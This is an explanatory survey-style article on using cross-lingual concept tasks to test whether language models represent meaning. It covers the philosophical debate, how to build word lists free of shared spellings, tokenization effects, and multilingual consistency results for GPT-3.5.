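# Cross-lingual concept tasks as a test of meaning in language models

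## What translation can show about form and meaning

A cross-lingual concept task tests a language model by changing the language while keeping the concept the same. For example, English "book", French "livre" and Chinese 书 have the same meaning but no letters in common, so a model that treats them alike cannot be relying on spelling. Researchers use these tasks to find out whether a model that has learned from text represents what words mean, or only which strings of characters tend to occur together.

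A *concept* is what a word and its translations have in common, and it is written in capitals (BOOK) when no particular language matters. The *surface form* is how a language expresses the concept. It covers the spelling, the script, the language itself and the pieces a model splits the word into. A word on its own does not always pick out one concept. For example, the French word "livre" can mean a book or a pound, of weight or of money.

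Even when spelling gives no clues, a model could still translate by memorizing word pairs. Training text includes dictionaries, phrase books and pages that give the same sentence in two languages, so a model could store "book = livre" as just another pair of strings that occur together. It would then translate the word correctly, but might be unable to use anything it had learned about books from English text to answer a question in French. Translation is therefore a weak test of meaning. Better tests check whether knowledge carries over from one language to the other, and whether the two words lead to similar states inside the model.

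### The parts of a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

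So the model only ever has to supply one thing, a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far.

The usual design for a language model is the transformer, a stack of layers that all work on lists of numbers of the same length. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe this design in Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023. Llama-2 is old and small by present standards, but most of the evidence on this subject comes from small open models because outside researchers can examine their internal workings. The smallest version has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32 layers, and 4,096 numbers for each token position. The largest has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position.

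The computation starts with a lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of numbers, its *embedding*, and at this stage two words from different languages are simply two separate entries. Each layer then adds something to the list at each position:

h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + fⱼ( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here h(i, j) is the *representation* at position i after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes from that position and all earlier ones. Inside fⱼ, a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. After a few layers, the representation at the last token of a sentence can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. Because representations stay the same length from layer to layer, researchers can compare different layers or copy a representation from one run of the model into another.

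The last part is the output step. A table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, U, turns the final representation at position n into one score (a *logit*) per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

z = U · h(n, final layer), P(next token = t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

One of Wendler and colleagues' prompts lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation, then gives "fleur" (flower) and stops where the Chinese word should begin. The right next token is 花. The model computes its prediction at the last position of the prompt, several tokens after "fleur", so attention has to bring over both the concept FLOWER and the information that the answer should be in Chinese. Both end up in one list of 4,096 numbers. Most of the experiments on representations test whether the model keeps the two separate on the way to its answer, with a representation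 of FLOWER that would work just as well for an answer in Russian or German.

The training data give some reason to expect sharing between languages, but not a conclusive one. Llama-2's training text was 89.70% English and 0.13% Chinese, so a model that could reuse what it learned from English would have much less to learn from Chinese. Still, 0.13% of two trillion tokens is 2.6 billion tokens, which is plenty for learning common Chinese words separately. Only experiments can show which happened.

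### Can form alone teach meaning?

Such experiments are interesting because of an argument that they should be pointless. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and that one can know this without running an experiment. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate with it. On this view, more text does not help, because text contains only the expressions and not the things outside language that they relate to.

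Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages over a cable on the sea floor. An extremely clever octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, or for instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered bears or coconuts.

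Bender and Koller add two cases that are closer to machine learning. In one, a model trains on the text of Java programs, with no examples of what any program does when it runs, and then has to execute one. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are unfair, which is their point. Someone who knew the meaning of Java or of English could pass, but the training data leave out what that takes.

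The octopus thought experiment has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore changed the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch, and the open question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything in themselves or only to the people who read them. The premise that language models have only form has weakened too. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that many models now take in images, and that an agent which deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on the word "delete". They also note that most of this feedback still reaches the model as text. None of this affects the argument in principle, which concerns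 a system that has only form.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the argument's starting assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Their most useful example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, and a society of intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so acquaintance with them cannot be what determines the concept. They all share the same role, in that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Similarly, f = m · a states how force, mass and acceleration relate without defining them, and most people who use it could say very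 little about what the terms ultimately refer to.

Philosophers call this position conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model can learn a lot from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that text gives a model everything. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and grant that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They also conclude that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine which meanings it has, because its architecture and training data are not enough to show this.

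In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) cite a translation result by Lample and colleagues, who matched word embeddings learned separately from text in two languages without any list of which words correspond. As Ramidi and Scharp explain, one program adjusts one set of embeddings until a second program can no longer identify which language a vector came from. The procedure then generates its own dictionary and uses it to refine the match. With a further correction for words whose vectors are close to those of many others, the resulting word translations equalled or beat those of supervised methods on pairs such as English and Italian. This could only work if BOOK is related to its neighbours in English text much as it is in Italian text, which is roughly what a conceptual role theorist would hope for.

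Bender and Koller had considered this line of work two years earlier. They conceded that if translation systems trained only on separate texts in each language ever matched supervised ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding the sentences at all. Piantadosi and Hill therefore take such success as a sign of meaning, while Bender and Koller take it as a sign that translation demands less than people thought. No translation score will settle this dispute, because they disagree about what "meaning" covers. The field is similarly divided, with about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues agreeing that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

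Conceptual role theory still sets a demanding test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and to what follows from what. Placing the vector for "livre" near the vector for "book" would only be a start. Results on this stricter standard are mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode text written in a simple code. It succeeded in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely English sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps do not depend on how likely the sentence is. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do much better, but their accuracy still varies with the probability of the output, so surface form still affects answers that meaning, or at least the rule, should determine.

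### Which kind of meaning a translation test reaches

Both sides can accept the distinction between referential and inferential competence with words, which *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) takes from the philosopher Diego Marconi. Referential competence is the ability to relate words to the world, for example to pick out the dog in a room. Inferential competence is knowing how words relate to other words, for example that a dog is a mammal and that "puppy" is close in meaning to "dog". Someone with a good deal of inferential knowledge about aardvarks may be unable to point one out.

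Translation tests can show whether a model captures inferential meaning, but they can't test reference, because they only compare words with other words. They can establish that a model relates "livre" to "page", "lire" and "bibliothèque" as it relates "book" to "page", "read" and "library". In an example from Ramidi and Scharp, the English and Portuguese words for DRAGON play almost the same role in the two languages' embeddings, each close to the words for serpent and monster, even though dragons don't exist. Agreement between languages can arise from how people talk, whether or not the words refer to anything.

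Even where the things exist, relations between words may not determine which things the words refer to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows any chemistry, speakers on both planets say the same sentences about water and draw the same inferences from them. A translation test would therefore find a perfect match between the two versions of English, even though "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet.

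Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models' words may well refer to things in the world. They give the example of a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and a false one. The student can still say false things about Peano, because the name refers to him through a chain of use that goes back through a community of speakers, whatever the student believes. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on that community's text may inherit the connection in the same way, though they stop short of saying that it does. If they are right, reference depends on the history of the words, which a researcher could not discover through these tests or even by measuring every number inside the model.

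Shared structure across languages could still bear on reference. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) contrasts Bender and Koller's view with an argument it attributes to Anders Søgaard, that reference is probably learnable from raw text because higher-order patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across modalities such as text and images. But only the comparison with images goes beyond language, and comparing English with French does not provide it. An experiment with GPT-3 that van Duijn and colleagues describe comes closer, although it too presented its small grid world as text. The model saw a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in the grid and then handled direction words it had not seen there. It still did so when the experimenters rotated the world, but not when they scrambled the mapping between words and directions. The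 model already had the relations between the words, and a few examples were enough to attach them to the grid.

Any evidence of meaning from a translation experiment is therefore evidence of meaning in Piantadosi and Hill's sense. That evidence is still useful, because a model could easily lack this kind of meaning, and an experiment can determine whether a given model has it.

### Four claims about what a model shares between languages

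Papers on this subject tend to report that a model "shares concepts" across languages, and the phrase can stand for at least four different claims:

1. **Same answers.** The model gives the same answer to a question and to its translation.
2. **Similar representations.** A word and its translation produce similar representations inside the model.
3. **Shared use.** The model uses a representation common to several languages to produce its output.
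4. **Hidden content.** The model's representations hold content that its output lacks.

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for claims about machine cognition: what a model does, what information its representations encode, and whether it makes causal use of that information. These correspond to same answers, similar representations and shared use. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, but none implies another. A model might give the same answers in English and French from separate stores of knowledge for each language. The information a model encodes is most interesting where its answers differ between languages.

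A model is evidence against *same answers* if it answers a question differently in English and German, although it can translate the question correctly. A wrong answer is not evidence against the claim if it is the same in both languages. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, give the example of a model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The capital is Rabat, but the two answers agree. To keep the test fair, Ohmer and colleagues have the model translate the questions itself, so that both versions should mean the same to the model. They found many disagreements in GPT-3.5, even on simple facts. However, a model that disagrees with itself may still have the concept and be confused by the wording of a prompt or the format of the answer, just as a child may fail a test because they didn't understand the question.

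*Similar representations* would be doubtful if "book" were no nearer to "livre" than to random French words, or if the representations grouped words by language at every layer and never by content. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tests for the two kinds of grouping separately, using language identity for form and semantic content for meaning. In XLM-R, a multilingual model, differences of language became harder to detect during training and concentrated in the lower layers, while differences of meaning became easier to detect and settled in the deeper ones. The reverse pattern would have counted against the claim. "Similar" is also ambiguous. Ramidi and Scharp point out that two sets of embeddings trained on the same data from different random starts will place "cat" in different directions, while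 the relations among all the words stay the same. Two languages could likewise have the same internal layout in different regions of one model. That would satisfy a conceptual role theorist, but a later layer that reads from one region would get no information from the other.

Researchers may also find similarities between a model's representations that the model itself doesn't use, so showing *shared use* requires an intervention. Van Duijn and colleagues give a clear example from outside translation. A small transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello encoded the state of the board. When researchers edited the encoded board, the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. The counterpart for translation is activation patching, in which researchers copy representations from one run of the model into another and check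 whether the output changes. Suppose they copy the representation of BOOK from an English prompt into a prompt that would otherwise produce "fleur". If the model outputs "livre", that is evidence of shared use. If it still outputs "fleur", the copied representation had no effect at that point, however closely it resembled its French counterpart. If it outputs "book", the representation carried its language along with the concept. Such causal evidence remains sparse for linguistic understanding, according to van Duijn and colleagues, and because it requires access to a model's weights, most of it concerns small models and narrow tasks.

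Whether a model has *hidden content* depends on what one counts as output. A model that writes the wrong word may still have given the right one a high probability, in which case the content reached the output step but the word was not chosen. Van Duijn and colleagues mention base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, that cannot answer a test in the required format but show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to alternative completions. Researchers therefore speak of hidden knowledge only where a score computed from the representations reveals something that no score computed from the output probabilities does. Even then, the claim fails if the content came from the tool used to read the representations. This tool is often a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the representations. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task from its own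 training examples, so the content it seems to find in the model may be content it learned in training.

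## Choosing concepts and words so that spelling cannot give the answer

Every test of these claims starts with a list of concepts and the words for them in each language. A bad list can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate which concepts a model represents. "Pollution" is spelled the same in French and English, so a model can translate it by copying, without representing the concept. If the list gives "wife" as the only translation of "femme", a model that correctly answers "woman" will seem to lack the concept.

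Making a good list means choosing the concepts, collecting the acceptable words for each, removing words whose spelling gives the answer away, balancing frequency and word class, and deciding how to score the answers.

### How far spelling alone can take a model

*Cognates* are words from a common origin that have similar spellings and the same meaning, such as English "soup" and Spanish "sopa". *Cross-lingual homographs* look alike but differ in meaning, such as English "gift" and German "Gift", which means poison. Many translation pairs, such as English "book" and French "livre", are neither.

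Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested five older open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on all three types. They showed each model an English word next to a Spanish, French or German one and asked whether the two have the same meaning. Llama-3.1 was right on 94% of cognates, 72% of pairs with the same meaning but different spellings, and 29% of homographs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

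The results are starker for words with identical spellings, where four of the five models scored 100% on cognates and between 0% and 8.8% on homographs. A program that answered "same meaning" whenever the two strings matched would score 100% and 0%, so these four models barely outperformed string matching. The fifth model, BLOOMZ, answered "different" to almost everything. It scored 90% on homographs overall but 22% on cognates, so a test with only homographs would have made it look like the best of the five.

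When the same models had to choose between two definitions of a single word, their accuracy was about equal for the three types, even though the wrong definition for a homograph was its meaning in the other language. The models may therefore rely on spelling mostly when a prompt puts two words side by side.

Copying also occurs in ordinary translation. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) examines French-to-English translations by EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The model left "coin" and "course" unchanged, where the right answers were "corner" and "racing". It also copied "balustrade", which was marked wrong because the word list expected "rail". But English has borrowed "balustrade", so the translation was reasonable. Copying "pollution" is marked correct, but it doesn't show whether the model understood the word.

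Körner and colleagues examined 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training and found that by the second one, the model consistently repeated English words when asked to. Early versions also tended to copy when the task was to translate. The prompts may have encouraged this. Each one starts with five solved examples, and in one French–English prompt shown in the paper, three of the five are "animal", "base" and "cage", which have the same spelling in both languages. These three examples fit copying as well as translation, so the ban on identical spellings should cover the examples as well as the test words.

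### Which concepts languages agree on

A translation test also assumes that both languages have the concept, which is often not quite true. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, compared how languages express 83 concepts, using translations of the Bible because a given verse has nearly the same meaning in all of them. Their method, Conceptualizer, goes from English to another language and back. For HAIR in Yoruba, it works as follows:

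1. Find all verses with "hair" in the English text.
2. Search the Yoruba text for the string whose occurrences correlate most strongly with those verses. If it covers less than 90% of them, add the best string for the remainder, up to five strings in all. Here the search finds "irun".
3. Take the verses that contain "irun" and run the same search in English. This finds both "hair" and "wool".

Yoruba has one word where English has two. The Swahili word "tumbo" means both "belly" and "womb", and Chinese, Japanese and Korean have one concept for mouth and entrance.

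Liu and colleagues call a concept *stable* if this round trip usually ends where it began:

σ(F) = (occurrences linked from F that also link back to F) / (all occurrences linked from F)

Here F is the English concept, and an occurrence is one verse in one language that contains a matching string. BIRD usually leads back to BIRD, while MERCY often leads to "pity" or "poor".

They suspected that concrete concepts would be more stable, because speakers of all languages perceive the same physical things, such as birds. To test this, they took people's ratings of how concrete English words are, excluded concepts in the middle of the scale, and counted a concept as stable if σ was at least 0.6. They found that 65% of the concrete concepts were stable and 88% of the stable concepts were concrete. Together with the reported accuracy of 71% on 69 concepts, these figures imply that about 30 of 46 concrete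 concepts were stable, compared with about 4 of 23 abstract ones.

That is a large difference, but about a third of the concrete concepts are still unstable. Even a concept that is easy to draw may not be stable. Words for the moon often also mean "month", words for the sun often also mean "day", and words for seed often also mean "offspring". The study uses religious text, and it takes both its concepts and its concreteness ratings from English, so it would find different divergences if it started from Chinese.

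These results matter for a widely used word set. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified form of the language. Such a list favours concepts on which languages agree. I expect results based on it to overstate how much a model shares between languages across its whole vocabulary, because the list leaves out concepts like MERCY, which may have no single meaning common to those languages. The list is still a sensible place to look for any sharing at all, because differences between the languages could not explain a model's failure to connect "dog" with "chien". Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts, and mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as one they did not try.

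NorthEuraLex offers a wider choice, with 1,016 concepts in 107 languages. In *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024) use it with the concepts sorted into domains such as kinship, emotions and the body. A researcher could draw equally from each domain. They also treat it as an open question whether even "green" and "vert" mean quite the same thing, and they check their similarity measures using lexical gaps, where one language has no word for a concept.

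### Collecting every acceptable word

The next step is to list all the acceptable words for each concept in each language. This has to come before the check for similar spellings. "Freedom" and "liberté" look unrelated, but "liberty" is also a correct answer and is spelled almost like the French word.

Dumas and colleagues took synonyms from BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary, so that "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for SHOP. This keeps many correct answers from being marked wrong, although two of these three are also English words. Körner and colleagues tried BabelNet too, but gave it up because it returned unwanted synonyms, such as street names for LSD under "acid", that were hard to filter out automatically, especially in Welsh and Swahili. Longer lists also made it more likely that two different concepts would share a word in at least one of their 11 languages.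 They therefore kept one expected translation per concept and had people examine the errors.

Accepting only one translation makes some right answers look wrong. "Femme" means both "woman" and "wife", but the list expected "wife" and EuroLLM answered "woman". The model also answered "fisherman" for "pécheur", which means "sinner". This looks like a real error, a confusion with "pêcheur" (fisherman), which differs only in its accent, although Körner and colleagues give "pécheur" as another word with several senses. Someone who knows both languages has to check such cases, because the score doesn't distinguish a valid alternative from an error.

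Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, used Google Translate to collect translations and synonyms for 400 English words in 35 other languages. This is quick, but the number of synonyms varies a lot between languages. Their list averages 12.9 accepted answers per word in Russian and Romanian, 7.7 in French, 1.7 in Swahili, and 1 in Chinese, Telugu and Amharic. A model that gives a good but less common translation will usually get credit for it in Russian but not in Amharic. Most of the short lists belong to low-resource languages, so part of any gap between high- and low-resource languages could come from the scoring. Bafna and colleagues had people check 100 words each in Polish and Turkish, with good results, but these languages have about ten accepted answers per word, so the check is weak evidence about languages with only one.

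### Removing overlaps and balancing the rest

Tanwar and colleagues measure how similar two words look to a model by comparing their tokens:

overlap(w₁, w₂) = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁ ∪ T₂|

T₁ and T₂ are the sets of tokens in the two words. If a model split "liberty" into "libert" and "y", and "liberté" into "libert" and "é", the words would share one token out of three, an overlap of 0.33. For English and French, the average overlap across the five models was 0.27 for cognates, 0.37 for homographs and 0.03 for other translations. Because models split words differently, a word list with little overlap in one model may have more in another. The measure also can't detect differences in meaning. Tanwar and colleagues removed "police" by hand because in French it can also mean a font or a policy.

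Researchers should check for words shared between concepts and for spellings shared between languages. For their patching experiments, Körner and colleagues paired only concepts that have no word in common in any language, so an answer belongs to only one of the two concepts. But a concept could still have the same spelling in two languages, so "pollution" could stay in the set.

Dumas and colleagues had a stricter rule, because they scored only the first token of an answer. In every language whose probability they tracked, the words for the two concepts had to start with different tokens. The words for a single concept also had to start with different tokens in any two of those languages. The researchers went through all possible pairs of concepts in random order and kept those that passed until they had 200. In their first experiment, the 200 pairs contained only 41 different source concepts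 and 38 target concepts. Because many pairs share a concept, they are not independent, and error bars computed over the 200 pairs are probably too narrow. Körner and colleagues repeated concepts less often, with 398 different concepts in 256 pairs.

Removing cognates from an English–French list tilts it back towards concrete concepts, even if its author meant to include abstract ones, because English took much of its abstract vocabulary from French and Latin. Adding a language such as Chinese helps. JUSTICE, for example, is spelled the same in English and French but is 正义 in Chinese.

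The remaining words should be balanced for frequency and word class. Körner and colleagues cite earlier work that found models align frequent words better across languages. If the abstract words on a list are also rarer, a researcher can't tell which property makes them harder. A researcher can address this by sorting the candidates into frequency bands and drawing the same number from each band for every word class. None of the three teams did this in advance. Körner and colleagues used a set that ranges from everyday words to "acetylcholine" and examined the effect of frequency afterwards. They used English word counts to estimate how often words appeared in the model's training data, and they examined only translations into English, where they thought the estimate was most reliable.

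Bafna and colleagues used 100 nouns, 100 verbs, 100 adjectives and 100 adverbs, whereas Körner and colleagues used only nouns. Using one word class avoids mixing effects that differ between classes, but results for nouns may not hold for verbs. Even with one class, a word on its own can be ambiguous. For example, "hope" and its Chinese translation 希望 can each be a noun or a verb.

### Scoring the answers

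Scoring by the first token is convenient because it needs only one prediction and gives a probability instead of a yes or no. However, it can count a wrong word as correct. As Körner and colleagues point out, "organ" and "organizer" may start with the same token. In Dumas and colleagues' example, the first token of "nuage", the French word for CLOUD, is "nu", which is also the French word for naked.

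Körner and colleagues therefore scored whole words:

Acc = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of test items, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, yᵢ is the expected word, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. With a list of synonyms, ŷᵢ can match any word on the list. They let the model produce five tokens, cut the answer off at the closing quotation mark, and also accepted answers that began with the expected word, such as "absence of desire" for "absence". Anyone who reuses this rule should require the match to end at a word boundary, or "organizer" will count as "organ" again.

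In the patching experiments, native speakers also labelled the answers that did not match as synonyms, more general words, more specific words, untranslated words or plain errors, among other categories. These labels are much more informative than a single accuracy figure. They are needed because patching can shift a model from one sense of a word to another, which may look like better translation. Labelling takes judgement, though, and on 120 English outputs three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

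### Three word sets compared

Körner and colleagues built their set from Multi-SimLex, a collection of 1,888 word pairs that people had translated into many languages for a study of word similarity. They ignored the original pairings, extracted 2,147 concepts, and then selected nouns from these. Bafna and colleagues asked ChatGPT for English words, kept those that appear in the dictionary WordNet, and removed names and culturally specific terms by hand.

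| Word set | Concepts | Accepted answers | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | 200 picturable words | BabelNet synonyms, scored by first token | Concepts that most languages have; credit for synonyms | Abstract concepts; many repeats after filtering |
| Körner and colleagues | 2,147 from Multi-SimLex, 398 of them used | One human translation, scored as a whole word | Abstract and rare concepts; human translations even for Welsh and Swahili | Credit for synonyms; protection against copying |
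| Bafna and colleagues | 400 words in four word classes | Google Translate synonyms, scored as whole words | Verbs, adjectives and adverbs; 36 languages | Equal strictness across languages |

I would trust the first set most to show whether a model can share a concept at all, and the second to show how far sharing extends, provided that someone reads the errors. Only the third can be used to compare word classes, but comparisons between its languages need care.

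### Six candidates for an English, French and Chinese set

Suppose a researcher wants concepts that work in every direction between English, French and Chinese.

| Concept | English | French | Chinese | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD | cloud | nuage | 云, 云彩 | Keep. The words have one main meaning and look nothing alike. |
| MOUTH | mouth | bouche | 嘴, 口 | Keep, but put only 嘴 in prompts, because 口 can also mean an entrance. Accept both as answers. |
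| HAPPINESS | happiness | bonheur | 幸福, 快乐 | Keep as an abstract concept. With only one Chinese word on the list, right answers would count as errors. |
| POLLUTION | pollution | pollution | 污染 | Drop. Copying gives the right answer between English and French. |
| CORNER | corner | coin | 角落 | Drop. Copying the French word gives an English word for money. |
| WIFE | wife | femme, épouse | 妻子 | Drop. "Femme" also means woman, and "épouse" is close to English "spouse". |

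Some of these decisions depend on the purpose. POLLUTION would be fine in a set with only English and Chinese. CORNER is useful in a separate set of traps, next to cognates of similar frequency, because a model that copies spelling will do well on the cognates and badly on the traps. The three remaining concepts still need to be checked against the model's tokens, particularly CLOUD if the score depends on the first token.

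### Shared spelling in the training data

Even a perfect word list controls for spelling only at test time. English and French training texts both contain "Paris", "DNA" and "pollution", and a model normally uses the same embedding for a token in both languages. During training, these shared tokens, or *anchor points*, might lead the model to represent the two languages similarly. The similarity between "book" and "livre" inside the model would then result from the shared spelling of other words.

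Researchers tested this around 2020 on BERT-type models, which learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) describes Fake-English, made by shifting the numerical code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. It keeps the grammar and meanings of English but shares no characters with any other language. Models trained on two languages could still apply what they learned in one to the other, and removing the overlap in characters reduced their performance very little.

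Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, obtained a similar result by adding a language label to every item in the vocabulary, so that even "Paris" became two entries. They trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in other languages. Without shared vocabulary, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.1% in French and from 68.9% to 67.7% in Chinese. Sharing the model's layers mattered far more. When each language had its own embeddings and first six of eight layers, accuracy in Chinese was 34.4%, about what guessing would give.

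For several years this suggested that shared spelling was a minor factor, but Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found a large effect in small models that predict the next token, as current language models do. They trained 24 models on English plus one other language and varied which tokens the two languages shared. On the same kind of task, removing all shared tokens reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 42.7% in Spanish and from 63.3% to 36.4% in Chinese.

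In these models, tokens with similar meanings in the two languages still had more similar representations than tokens with different meanings, but the effect was much weaker than with a fully shared vocabulary. Kallini and colleagues also trained models in which the two languages shared only tokens with different meanings. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, the shared tokens had more similar representations than tokens with the same meaning. Shared spelling alone can therefore make two representations highly similar.

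It isn't clear why the two generations of experiments disagree. They differ in the training task, the data and the length of training, and Kallini and colleagues suggest that longer training might change their result. The earlier models may also have been helped by Wu and colleagues' training procedure, which sometimes replaced a word with a random one that could come from the other language.

Even a few tokens shared between languages may be enough for a model to align them. *mOthello* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with toy languages for Othello moves, four shared tokens were sufficient for nearly perfect alignment between two languages. Ordinary multilingual models have far more. With a word list that avoids shared spellings, a researcher can show that such a model treats "book" and 书 alike, but not that it would have learned to do so without any shared spellings in its training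 text.

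## Asking for the same knowledge in several languages

The simplest test with a list of concepts is to ask a model about them in several languages and compare the answers. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, so outside researchers can use it on commercial models. The results are evidence about the first of the four claims, that a model gives the same answer to a question and its translation.

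### Multisense consistency

Ohmer and colleagues call their version of the test *multisense consistency*. The name comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who used "sense" for the way an expression presents what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in two ways, and a question and its translation ask the same thing in two ways. The test has four steps:

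1. Ask the model n questions in English and record its answers, R.
2. Have the same model translate the questions, or paraphrase them in English.
3. Ask it the new versions and record those answers, R*.
4. Calculate how often the two sets of answers agree:

C(R, R*) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*)

Here rᵢ and rᵢ* are the two answers to question i, and f is 1 if they count as the same and 0 otherwise. For multiple-choice tasks this is easy, since "yes" and "ja" stand for the same option. For open questions, Ohmer and colleagues wrote lists of equivalent names, so that "Gothenburg" and "Göteborg" agree. If neither answer is on any list, they count as the same only if the strings are identical. This rule can miss agreement on a wrong answer, because "Marrakesh" and "Marrakesch" would count as different unless a list contained both.

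A consistency score means little without something to compare it with. One reference point is how often the model agrees with itself when it gets exactly the same English question twice, since its answers vary a little at random. Accuracy also limits the score. If a and a* are the model's accuracies on the two versions, then

max(0, a + a* − 1) ≤ C ≤ 1 − |a − a*|

A model that is right 80% of the time in English and 60% in German can have a consistency anywhere from 40% to 80%.

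The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the languages were German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. The tasks were simple factual questions and four standard benchmarks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, German | Agreement, same English question twice | Agreement, English paraphrase | Agreement, German | Agreement, Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
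| Olympic downhill medallists | 37.6 | 35.0 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| Writers' years of birth | 76.2 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| Company headquarters | 78.2 | 75.4 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (PAWS) | 75.6 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (XNLI) | 43.7 | 50.0 | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 82.8 |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | 84.4 | 85.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
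| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 85.9 | 81.2 | 97.1 | – | 84.7 | 83.3 |

Agreement between languages is nearly always well below both the upper limit and the agreement between two identical questions. For company headquarters in German, for example, the limit is 97.2% and the agreement is 89.4%.

However, the paraphrases often did no better than the translations, and on the skiing questions the English paraphrase did worse than the German translation. GPT-3.5 named Brigitte Oertli when asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, but named Karin Dedler when the question was paraphrased in English. So some of the disagreement between languages is probably just sensitivity to wording. Studies that report a cross-lingual consistency score should also report a paraphrase score.

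### Failed translation or failed understanding

Because GPT-3.5 translated the questions itself, bad translations could also have caused disagreements. The clearest evidence against this is its performance on arithmetic with spelled-out numbers, such as "three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three". GPT-3.5 translated both numbers correctly into German in 99.6% of cases, but it got only 45.2% of the sums right in German, compared with 99.4% in English. A model can therefore translate a word and still be unable to use what it knows in the other language. The Swedish results are less clear because GPT-3.5 got only 81.0% of the translations right, along with 19.2% of the sums.

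For the other tasks, native speakers checked the translated instructions and found them largely accurate, though a little close to the English. Ohmer and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the best-rated translations, which changed the consistency scores by −2.7 to 2.0 points. When they replaced the model's translations with the benchmarks' reference translations, consistency fell in six of seven cases. So translation errors explain little of the disagreement.

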